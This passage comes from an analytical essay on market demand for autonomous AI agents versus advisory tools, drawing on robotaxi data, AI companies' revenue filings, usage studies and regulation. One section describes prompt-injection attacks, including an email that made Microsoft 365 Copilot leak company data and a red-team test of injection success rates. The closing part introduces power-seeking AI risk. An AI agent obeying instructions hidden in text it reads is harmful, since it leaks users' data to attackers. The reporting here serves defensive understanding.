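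Supervision also adds little burden for a private buyer, because the driver has to be in the car anyway. But a taxi company saves no wages with a system that needs a driver. Premise 2 of the market claim, that advice delivers nearly all the value of action, is even more clearly false for a passenger who cannot drive.

A driver who rarely has to intervene may stop watching. Google tested a motorway driving system on its employees in 2013 and filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. It dropped the product and concentrated on cars that needed no driver. Other companies sold driver assistance widely, although American insurance researchers found little evidence in 2024 that partial automation prevented crashes.

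Some Tesla customers paid in advance for autonomy. In 2016 the company began charging $3,000, on top of the price of driver assistance, for a "full self-driving" capability that did not yet exist, and by 2022 the price had reached $15,000. Nine years after the first sales, the system still needed supervision, and Tesla's finance chief said that only about 12 percent of its cars had the paid version. The low share could reflect the price, the need for supervision or a lack of interest.

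Mercedes sold a system that let drivers look away from the road, and accepted responsibility for the car while the system was on. In America it worked only on certain motorways in slow traffic, and drivers had to be ready to take over within ten seconds. Mercedes dropped it from the updated S-Class in 2026, citing weak demand and high costs. This is some evidence for the market claim, but buyers were offered only a short rest in slow traffic, which is worth much less than a whole journey without driving.

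### When the company answers for the driving

Driver assistance also leaves most of the legal responsibility with the driver. After the Uber crash, prosecutors charged the test driver and not the company. But in 2025 a Florida jury held Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with Autopilot on. The jury held the driver responsible for the other two-thirds and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

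A passenger in a driverless taxi isn't responsible for the driving, and lawmakers are still adapting to this. When police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025, they had no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance instead. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024 but not yet fully in force, makes a company responsible for how its self-driving cars drive.

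In terms of the break-even model, more of the loss from a mistake then falls on the company that decides how much autonomy to grant, which gives it a reason to restrict its cars to places and conditions they can handle. Waymo stopped using Californian freeways for more than two months in 2026. It also keeps staff on call to give advice when a car's software can't reliably determine what to do. Hubbard reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in one quarter, about four for every 100 rides or one every 200 miles. The cars drive themselves between these requests, so a few people can support many cars.

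This arrangement can fail when many cars need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark and Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some blocked junctions while they waited. A software fault can also affect every car. That same month, Waymo recalled its fleet's software because cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. The correction also reached the whole fleet, which is impossible with human drivers.

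### What the crash figures can support

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published the most detailed comparison of its cars with human drivers. They compared the cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel to human crash rates, which they calculated from police records and traffic estimates for the same areas. The cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Because there were so few serious-injury crashes, the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 99 percent.

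The study counted crashes regardless of fault, which avoids arguments about blame. However, it covered only ordinary streets, and the human average includes people who were drunk, exhausted or driving old cars, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The study also had to adjust for minor injuries that people never report to the police. The researchers worked for Waymo, though the company publishes its crash data for others to check.

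California's figures for 2026 come from a regulator but don't include a comparison with human drivers. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, down from about 10 the quarter before. The count includes any contact, however slight, and people rarely report a scraped bumper to the police, so comparing this rate with police statistics would be misleading.

Deaths are harder still to compare. In 2016 RAND, an American research institute, calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it killed no more people per mile than human drivers. Waymo passed 300 million miles in October 2026 (Fraga, *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*, 2026), but its cars have been involved in a few fatal crashes, including one in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars,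 among them an empty Waymo. There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries, but not yet enough to tell how they compare on deaths. The company now drives 50 million miles a quarter (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026), so the comparison should improve quickly.

### The car with its own opinions

Naam asked whether people would want a self-driving car that had its own opinions and might refuse to enter certain neighbourhoods. Waymo's passengers name the destination and can change it or ask to stop on the way. They leave the route, the speed and thousands of small decisions to the car. They are paying for a car that decides most of how to make the trip, but there is no sign that they want one with goals of its own. Naam was therefore right about what customers would reject, though their willingness to pay for these rides still counts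 against the claim that they prefer tools.

Waymo's cars do not enter some neighbourhoods because the company limits the service to areas where it judges they can drive safely and profitably. A passenger who lives outside the boundary cannot override that limit. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the company announced the expansion, spread across five places, in October 2026.

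## Language-model agents: what customers have paid for since 2023

Language-model agents went from experiments that rarely finished a job to large sales in about three years, whereas Waymo's engineers worked for 11 years before the public could ride in their cars without a driver. Language-model agents are also a better test of the market claim, because the same companies sell both advice and action. A customer of Anthropic or OpenAI can ask the same model to explain how to repair a program or to make the repair itself.

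### The loop that turns a language model into an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer connects it to an ordinary program that gives it a goal and a list of tools for tasks such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. The agent then repeats four steps.

1. The model plans what to do next and writes a request to use a tool, in a format the program can read.
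2. The program runs the tool.
3. The program adds the result to a record of everything that has happened so far and sends the record back to the model.
4. The model reads the record and either makes another request or writes its final answer.

To fix an online shop that charges the wrong tax, an agent might search for the code that calculates tax, open the file, change a line and run the tests. If a test fails, the program around the model adds the error message to the record, and the model can try another repair. That program also controls what the model can do without approval, since it can run each of the model's requests immediately or ask the user first.

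Reading the results matters because mistakes otherwise accumulate. If an agent gets 5 percent of its steps wrong and never notices, it will complete a 50-step job without a mistake only about 8 percent of the time. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, it will succeed about 78 percent of the time. The same improvement would raise a one-step chatbot's accuracy from 95 to 99.5 percent, which many users would hardly notice. Better models can therefore make agents worth buying quite suddenly.

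### From chat to office agents

The first products to sell widely, including ChatGPT, left users to take any action themselves. GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub began selling in 2022 for $10 a month, suggested the next few lines of code. The programmer could accept them by pressing a key, but still had to run the code and diagnose any failures.

In March 2023 a developer, Toran Bruce Richards, released Auto-GPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed an open-ended goal, and the model wrote a list of tasks and worked through them. The program became popular with programmers, but it often repeated itself, lost track of what it had done and ran up GPT-4 charges without finishing the job. Its popularity suggests that people were curious about agents before the technology worked. It is weak evidence of commercial demand because the program was free,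 though users did pay OpenAI for the model.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of a model that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. It completed 14.9 percent of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, while people complete more than 70 percent. OpenAI's Operator followed in January 2025, for subscribers who paid $200 a month. Its model scored 38 percent on OSWorld, and Operator asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order. The subscription included much else, so its sales don't show how much customers valued Operator.

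Coding agents did much better. Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI released two versions of its rival, Codex, that April and May. Claude Code works through the loop and produces changes for the customer to review, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors. The programmer can inspect the finished work before using it instead of approving the code line by line.

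In January 2026 Anthropic extended the idea to office work with Claude Cowork, which reads files, operates applications and carries out multi-step tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic ran it inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that limits what it can damage, and added protection against deletions after a user accidentally lost files. In September Anthropic began merging Cowork with its chat application. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that users can now go from a simple question to a complex task in the same conversation. Someone who subscribes for the chat will get the agent too, so subscriber numbers will become a poorer guide to how many people wanted an agent.

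### What Anthropic's customers spent

The most detailed accounts are in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. Revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*). An amended version added the third quarter, when revenue was $16.96 billion, more than in the previous two quarters combined (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

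Anthropic put its annualised revenue at about $81 billion at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains that this figure scales up 28 days of usage charges and a month of subscriptions to a full year. Customers have not yet paid that much in a year, and multiplying third-quarter revenue by four gives $68 billion.

| Period | Total revenue | Charges for use | Subscriptions | Share from use |
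|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $3.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 83% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $13.1 billion | $3.2 billion | 80% |
| First nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | $26.3 billion | $6.9 billion | 79% |

These categories show how customers paid but not whether they used an agent. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at over $2.5 billion in February 2026. Anthropic's total was then $14 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026), so Claude Code accounted for about 18 percent. The share for all agents must have been higher, because other companies also build agents on Claude and pay for the model by use.

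About 11,900 of Anthropic's customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Together they supplied 74 percent of revenue, an average of $2.2 million each, while the other 40 million customers averaged about $230. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent, meaning that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. This is better evidence of demand than new customers would be, because these buyers already knew what the product could do. But they may have used Claude for more tasks, or given it to more employees, without letting it do more on its own.

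*看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, uses figures from Anthropic's prospectus to show what employers spent on coders and other office workers. In the third quarter, people on Claude's Enterprise plan who did not use Claude Code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average. The top 5 percent of Claude Code users on the same plan cost about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month. The gap between a typical coder and a typical office worker is smaller, because these figures compare the heaviest Claude Code users with the average for people who did not use it.

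Anthropic also stated in the prospectus that customers had taken up Cowork faster than they took up Claude Code at the same stage. The comparison favours Cowork, because Anthropic had far more customers to sell to by then. Its annualised revenue had grown from about $1 billion shortly before it launched Claude Code to $9 billion shortly before it launched Cowork.

### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

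OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, up from about $6 billion in 2024. Much of its business is still chat. The programmer Simon Willison points out in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, but only 50 million consumers paid for it. At $20 a month each, those subscribers would bring in $12 billion a year. Willison suspects that agents such as Claude Code, Cowork and Codex finally gave Anthropic and OpenAI a product that businesses will pay a lot for.

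Claude has too few users for its popularity as a chatbot to explain Anthropic's revenue, which supports his view. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6 percent for ChatGPT and 27.4 percent for Google's Gemini.

Google's accounts are harder to use because its cloud revenue, $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025, included storage, computing and office software. The Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in August 2026, according to Sacra, and most of them pay nothing.

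In January 2026, Microsoft reported 15 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant, which had a list price of $30 a month. That was about 3 percent of the more than 450 million commercial seats for its office software. Copilot began mainly as a product for drafting and summarising, and Microsoft added agents later. Its slow start therefore does little to support the claim that office workers prefer advice to agents, because most employers weren't buying much advice either.

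### Longer runs and larger bills

Developers pay for these models by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Sacra lists the price of Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A short chat exchange with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 1.4 cents.

An agent costs much more because it rereads its growing record at every step. Suppose it starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 500. A 50-step run reads 2.95 million tokens and costs $12.30. A 100-step run reads 10.9 million tokens and costs $44.60, so doubling the length more than triples the bill. Sellers charge less for text that the model has already read, and a 90 percent discount would reduce the cost of the two runs to about $2 and $6.

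These prices give the seller a reason to encourage long runs. Anthropic would earn three times as much from the $6 run as from the $2 run, even if the extra 50 steps achieved nothing. EconoTimes notes that some of the company's computing contracts require it to pay for capacity even when it goes unused. Revenue from running agents on computers that would otherwise sit idle helps cover those payments.

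Subscriptions have the opposite effect. At list prices, four of the $6 runs would cost more than the $20 an individual subscriber pays per month, so the seller has a reason to limit such runs. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reports that usage limits had frustrated many of Anthropic's customers. But subscriptions bring in only about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

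Competition also restrains the seller, since customers who pay for wasted steps can move to a cheaper rival. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 had cut customers' cost per task by about 40 percent compared with Opus 5. A customer would have to run two-thirds more tasks to spend as much as before. Lower prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

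### Do the sales show demand for autonomy?

Charging by use inflates agents' share of revenue, because the same customer pays far more for a long run than for a question. High spending on agents therefore doesn't mean that most uses are agentic. But charging by use also gives customers a reason to stop using agents that don't help them. A $6 run is justified if it saves four and a half minutes for a programmer whose time costs $80 an hour, and a firm that got nothing from such runs could save money at once by going back to short questions. The customers who increased their spending ninefold mostly moved from short questions to long runs instead.

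Some spending is accidental. A consultant told Axios that a client had mistakenly spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month (Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026)). If that is accurate, it was a noticeable part of Anthropic's revenue for the quarter. A company is unlikely to keep making an error this large, so spending by customers who have had time to review their bills is a better guide to demand.

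Better models explain much of the growth, but this is compatible with demand for agents, because better models made agents reliable enough to sell. Auto-GPT had offered a similar loop in 2023 and got little done. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in December 2024 to $9 billion a year later and $47 billion by May 2026, according to Futurum Group. If buyers had objected to delegation itself, improved agents should have sold as poorly as bad ones. Model quality also does not explain why some coders spend so much more than colleagues who can use the same models on the same Enterprise plan.

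Quality also matters when customers choose between sellers. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links the slowdown to Anthropic's models having become less useful in practice relative to OpenAI's. A firm that switches from Claude Code to Codex is still paying for an agent.

Now that Anthropic's accounts are public, customers' demand is easier to separate from investors' enthusiasm. Its shares opened 34 percent above their offer price in November (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026)), which reflects what investors expect people to buy later. Investors can also subsidise current sales, as they do Waymo's rides, but customers' payments covered about 97 percent of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in operating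 expenses in the third quarter. The subsidy may be larger than Anthropic's own accounts suggest, because some of its customers are start-ups that spend investors' money, and its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue.

The strongest reason not to generalise from these sales is that code is easy to check. Programmers can run tests, compare the old code with the new and restore the old version if something breaks, whereas a company can't undo an agent's negotiation with a supplier in the same way. The break-even model therefore predicts that buyers will let software act sooner in programming than in most work. Because programmers can check the finished code, a large part of what buyers paid for is freedom from approving each step, while they kept the chance to reject the result.

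There are signs of demand for broader work. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people used it for an average of 20 hours a week. Over seven months, the share of sessions spent on debugging fell by nearly half, and users more often had the agent run software, analyse data or write non-code documents. The estimated value of a typical task, based on what freelancers charge for similar jobs, rose by about 25 percent. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and people who have chosen a coding agent are not typical office workers.

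Even the $75 figure is consistent with some agentic work outside programming. The Enterprise plan starts at $20 a month per person, and usage is charged separately. At the prices above, another $50 would pay for about 3,500 short questions. If the average is close to $75, some of these people must be giving Claude long documents to read or whole jobs to do.

### Cancelled projects and returning staff

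Many buyers have been disappointed. In June 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear benefits or poor control of risks. Gartner also estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did, so some of the cancelled projects will have been relabelled chatbots.

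Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting cost first had lowered the quality of service, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. Klarna kept the assistant and estimated that by late 2025 it was doing the work of about 850 people.

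Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts in July 2025 after introducing a program that answered telephone calls. The bank had said the program reduced the number of calls to staff, but the staff's union said calls were rising and managers were having to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and withdrew the cuts.

Klarna and the bank both gave some of the work back to people, which counts against the idea that firms can hand over a whole job. But neither began having an employee approve every reply, so the two cases give less support to the market claim that buyers will return to software that advises.

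Surveys of businesses find modest gains and patchy use. According to Axios, the consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies in 2026 and concluded that "the value didn't arrive"; 40 percent said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. The survey covered AI in general, so the disappointing products may have been chatbots as often as agents. A company can also gain from faster work or better products without cutting its costs.

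McKinsey, another consulting firm, did ask about agents in an earlier survey of 1,993 people in 105 countries, conducted in mid-2025. Twenty-three percent said their organisation was expanding its use of an agent somewhere in the business, and 39 percent said it was experimenting with agents. In any single area of work, such as marketing or finance, no more than 10 percent said their organisation was expanding its use. Agents improved a great deal in the following year, so the figures are probably out of date, but they show how narrowly agents were used when Claude Code's sales were starting to grow quickly.

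In a Census Bureau survey in early 2026, which covered more ordinary businesses, fewer than one in five American firms said they had used AI of any kind in the previous two weeks. The survey gives a small restaurant the same weight as a bank, whereas Anthropic's revenue depends heavily on a few thousand large customers. Sales of agents can therefore reach tens of billions of dollars a year even though most firms have never bought one.

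## How much autonomy customers grant, and what holds them back

A company can pay for an agent and still have an employee approve everything it does, so sales don't show how much autonomy customers grant. Usage records are better evidence, particularly for Claude Code. Until August 2026, it required users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so the records show how often users chose to let it act without approval.

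### Short turns and fewer approvals

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed study of these records. It used Claude to classify millions of interactions because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them. For Claude Code, the researchers also timed how long the agent worked each turn before it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose over three months from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests it fell partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people went back from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

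The stakes of the work may also explain why most turns are short. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* usually gave agents only small tasks when working on production software, and these took between a few dozen seconds and a minute. One developer let an agent run for 20 to 25 minutes on a prototype, where a mistake matters less.

People with more experience of Claude Code were less likely to approve its actions one by one. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, compared with over 40 percent for those who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic infers that new users check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

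Some of this difference may have causes other than growing trust. The comparison includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Users this enthusiastic may have been more willing to delegate from the start. Others may have taken a while to find the setting.

### Is there a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concluded that there was a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than users gave them. One reason was that the longest turns had grown steadily, whereas they should have jumped with each model release if better models had caused the growth. Anthropic's staff also doubled their success rate on their hardest tasks between August and December 2025, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The evaluator METR had also estimated that Claude Opus 4.5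 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, far longer than almost any turn in Claude Code.

The comparison with METR's estimate is weak. The five hours measure how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, and a faster model can do the same job in a shorter turn. The estimate also refers to tasks that the model completes only half the time, so a buyer who won't leave an agent alone with one may be judging its abilities correctly. Steady growth in the longest turns shows that something besides the model changed, but that could have been the product or the mix of users rather than users' trust.

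Data from outside Anthropic also show that most turns are short, but they give more reason to doubt that time is a good measure of autonomy. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* analysed Claude Code records from companies and found a median turn length of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. Many of the longest turns involved long waits. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish, and another did nothing but check on something every ten minutes.

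OpenAI's records provide a better test because they cover people using the same product in different workplaces. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one week of June 2026, about two-thirds of outside users of OpenAI's Codex never ran two agents at once, while nearly nine in ten OpenAI employees ran at least two. The median employee had agents running for 2.5 hours a day. Employees at the 99th percentile had about 71 hours of agent work a day, or nearly three agents running around the clock.

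OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff were slow to adopt Codex too, and hardly used it in January 2026. By early April, it produced about 20 percent of the text they got from Codex and ChatGPT combined, and about a month later, roughly 75 percent. OpenAI was running training sessions at the time. At outside companies, the average legal user got only 1.9 percent of that combined text from Codex.

Johnston and colleagues argue that if only the model's ability mattered, people with the same model would use it in similar ways. Their comparison is good evidence that an overhang exists and that training and workplace habits account for part of it. It doesn't show how much outside customers would pay to close the gap, because OpenAI's staff can use as much AI as they like and the company is unusually keen for them to.

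Users are also giving agents larger jobs. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. An AI model estimated these times from a small sample of users. Part of the increase may reflect heavier use, because someone who uses Codex more often is more likely to send at least one big request.

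### What agents are allowed to change

What an agent can do depends on its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 177,436 public tools built for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, used a language model to separate tools that read or analyse data from those that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Tools that change things rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. Among tools published by registered companies, their share rose from 21 to 71 percent. The number of packages that let agents make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 in 13 months.

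Downloads are a rough guide to what agents do, because they count installations rather than actions, and Stein had figures for only about a fifth of the packages. Software development and other computing work made up about 90 percent of downloads, so the trend is weak evidence about other work. An agent with a payment tool may still have to ask before each payment. Stein cites a survey of people who deploy agents in which 68 percent typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. A later count by the AI company Cohere (2026) found 696,291 public tools, but it includes tools whether or not anyone uses them.

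Anthropic also examined about a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent, such as sending an email to a customer, seemed irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 percent) than in the simplest ones (87 percent), perhaps because complex tasks have too many steps for a person to approve each one. Anthropic's classifier sometimes labelled actions as having human involvement when they had none, so the figures for involvement are probably too high. On the other hand, Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone reviewed the results later.

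Surveys differ on how much autonomy organisations give AI agents. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) reports that every wholesale firm, 90 percent of retailers and 85 percent of construction firms in its survey let agents look things up but not act. But in a survey of 1,754 senior leaders by the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics, 41 percent said their organisations let agents make or approve important business decisions (EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*). These leaders came from government as well as business, and may not know exactly what their agents do.

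Some sellers' records suggest that customers are cautious. About 90 percent of the companies using Domo AI, a data analysis product, have its agents explore data, while only about 5 percent let them run workflows automatically, according to 商傳媒's *企業導入AI Agent真實現況曝光 僅5%放手自動化工作流程* (2026). Since people buy Domo mainly to explore data, this gap partly reflects what the product is for.

Businesses may also be growing less willing to let agents act without review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on VentureBeat's surveys of organisations that use autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75 percent either let agents make some changes to live systems without human review or planned to within a year. In August the figure was 56 percent. Companies rarely change policy that fast, so much of the fall may come from differences in who answered.

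### Mistakes that are hard to find and instructions hidden in text

Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort than checking code. In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its A$440,000 fee for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. Deloitte had used a language model for some of the work, and its staff had not caught the errors. As reliability improves, buyers in such fields will grant agents more autonomy, but slowly, because each check may take an expert hours.

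Security is a different problem because an attacker can cause mistakes on purpose. An agent reads emails and web pages written by strangers and may follow instructions hidden in them. In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security revealed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

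Defences have improved since. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test 72 such attacks ten times each, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). None of the 720 attempts worked against Claude models running with Anthropic's automatic safety check, but 42 (5.83 percent) worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a similar check. At that rate, an attacker with a dozen independent tries would have about a 50 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The test left out safeguards built into the companies' own browser extensions, so their finished products may do better.

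Making agents more reliable on ordinary work will not remove this obstacle, because attackers look for the rare cases where an agent fails and adapt when developers fix them. Limiting an agent's permissions helps even if an attack succeeds. For example, an agent that can read a customer's email but cannot send anything has no easy way to leak what it finds.

### Liability, insurance and licences

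A firm that lets an agent act is usually still responsible for the result. Since January 2026, California law has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care or that the AI didn't cause the harm. More reliable agents should lead to fewer claims and so lower liability costs, but firms cannot escape liability by removing the person who approves each action.

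Even an agent that reliably buys what its user wants can end up in a dispute over whether the shop permits it. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and entering customers' accounts without Amazon's permission. Shops will decide whether to admit agents based partly on whether doing so gains or loses them sales.

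Insurance can turn an unpredictable loss into a regular cost, but insurers have been wary of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let them exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A fault in a popular model could affect thousands of policyholders at once. A longer record of reliable work will make ordinary mistakes easier to insure, but it will do less to reassure insurers about widespread faults, because these may be too rare to show up in the record.

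Licensing rules can forbid autonomy outright. In August 2025, Illinois passed a law that prohibits AI from providing therapy or making therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work. The prohibition would still apply to more accurate AI unless the legislature changed the law.

Utah took the opposite approach with prescriptions. In January 2026 it began a trial letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines without a doctor approving each one. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Even if all 250 were correct, the state could be 95 percent confident only that the error rate was below about 1.2 percent. The trial excluded painkillers and drugs for attention disorders that people might misuse. Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance for the system. A test like this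 lets developers win more autonomy for their systems by making them reliable.

### The seller that stopped asking

Sellers impose limits too, but they can relax them quickly. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans. In this mode, a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

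Anthropic argued that approving requests had become a habit. Users accepted 97 percent of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. Anthropic then hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The share that testers stopped fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

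In the break-even model, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of mistakes is worth paying for only if the stakes are about five times as high as those that would justify paying one who catches 70 percent. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, so programmers protecting their own files might have caught more. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in longer runs. Even so, human reviewers would have to catch several times as many mistakes in real work as they did in the test to match the automatic check.

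Auto mode is designed never to approve sending a customer's code or passwords to an outside destination, so users must run such commands themselves or leave the mode. Anthropic initially left it off for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review it first, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems. Restrictions set by sellers are more likely than other restrictions on agents to ease as reliability improves, because sellers can measure the improvement and gain from letting customers use it.

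### Giving up approval without giving up control

Premise 1 of the market claim is that buyers want systems they can direct. Claude Code's users do, but they mostly direct the purpose of the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, using a classifier to identify who made each important decision. On average, people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and what counted as finished, but only about 20 percent of those about how to do it.

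Each instruction to Claude Code set off about ten actions on average. The typical number was 12 when the user seemed to be an expert in the task, compared with five for novices. Experts are best able to judge individual steps, yet they left more of them to the agent, perhaps because they could describe what they wanted more precisely. The study excludes sessions that run without a person present, so it understates how much Claude Code does without direction.

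Users also pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. They reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code asks them to approve, but only 3 percent of its requests to carry out an action. This strongly supports premise 1, though not tool AI.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a survey of 203 developers. Fifty-seven percent said they watched the agent and intervened when necessary, and 65 percent wanted it to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code. When asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of those who answered wanted firm limits, visible actions or changes they could undo, so greater reliability alone would not satisfy them.

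They supervised agents less carefully than these preferences imply. Among developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Only 20 percent of all respondents kept or checked a record of what their agents did. For six of the seven kinds of action in the survey, developers working on systems where a failure could cause serious harm approved actions without close review more often than others did. The break-even model predicts the opposite, so some of the autonomy users grant probably comes from inattention rather than a considered choice.

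Autonomy also varied much more between developers than between activities such as testing and planning. The developer accounted for about 28 percent of the variation and the activity for about 2 percent, though neither explained most of it. A vendor's average can therefore hide the difference between users who approve everything and users who approve almost nothing.

Anthropic's new default will make it easier to see how much people value approving each step. Users who want to approve each step now have to turn auto mode off, and the number who do will be better evidence of that preference than the number who never changed the old setting.

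## What the record implies for forecasts of AI agency

A forecast that AI will become more agentic can mean that people will more often let it act without approval, that they will give it broader and longer tasks, or that it will acquire goals of its own. The commercial evidence is strongest on the first of these. Banks, trading firms, advertisers and Waymo's passengers all let software act alone once it worked well enough. The evidence on broader and longer tasks is newer and comes mostly from programming. There is no sign in sales that customers want AI to have its own goals, but it could acquire them without customers wanting it to.

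Forecasters have rarely divided the subject in this way, so it takes some care to see which of these predictions their arguments support.

### Carlsmith's 80 percent

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave a probability for each. The second premise is that there will be strong incentives to build a certain kind of system, if it becomes feasible. Such a system has three properties:

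- It outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or business strategy.
- It makes and carries out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world.
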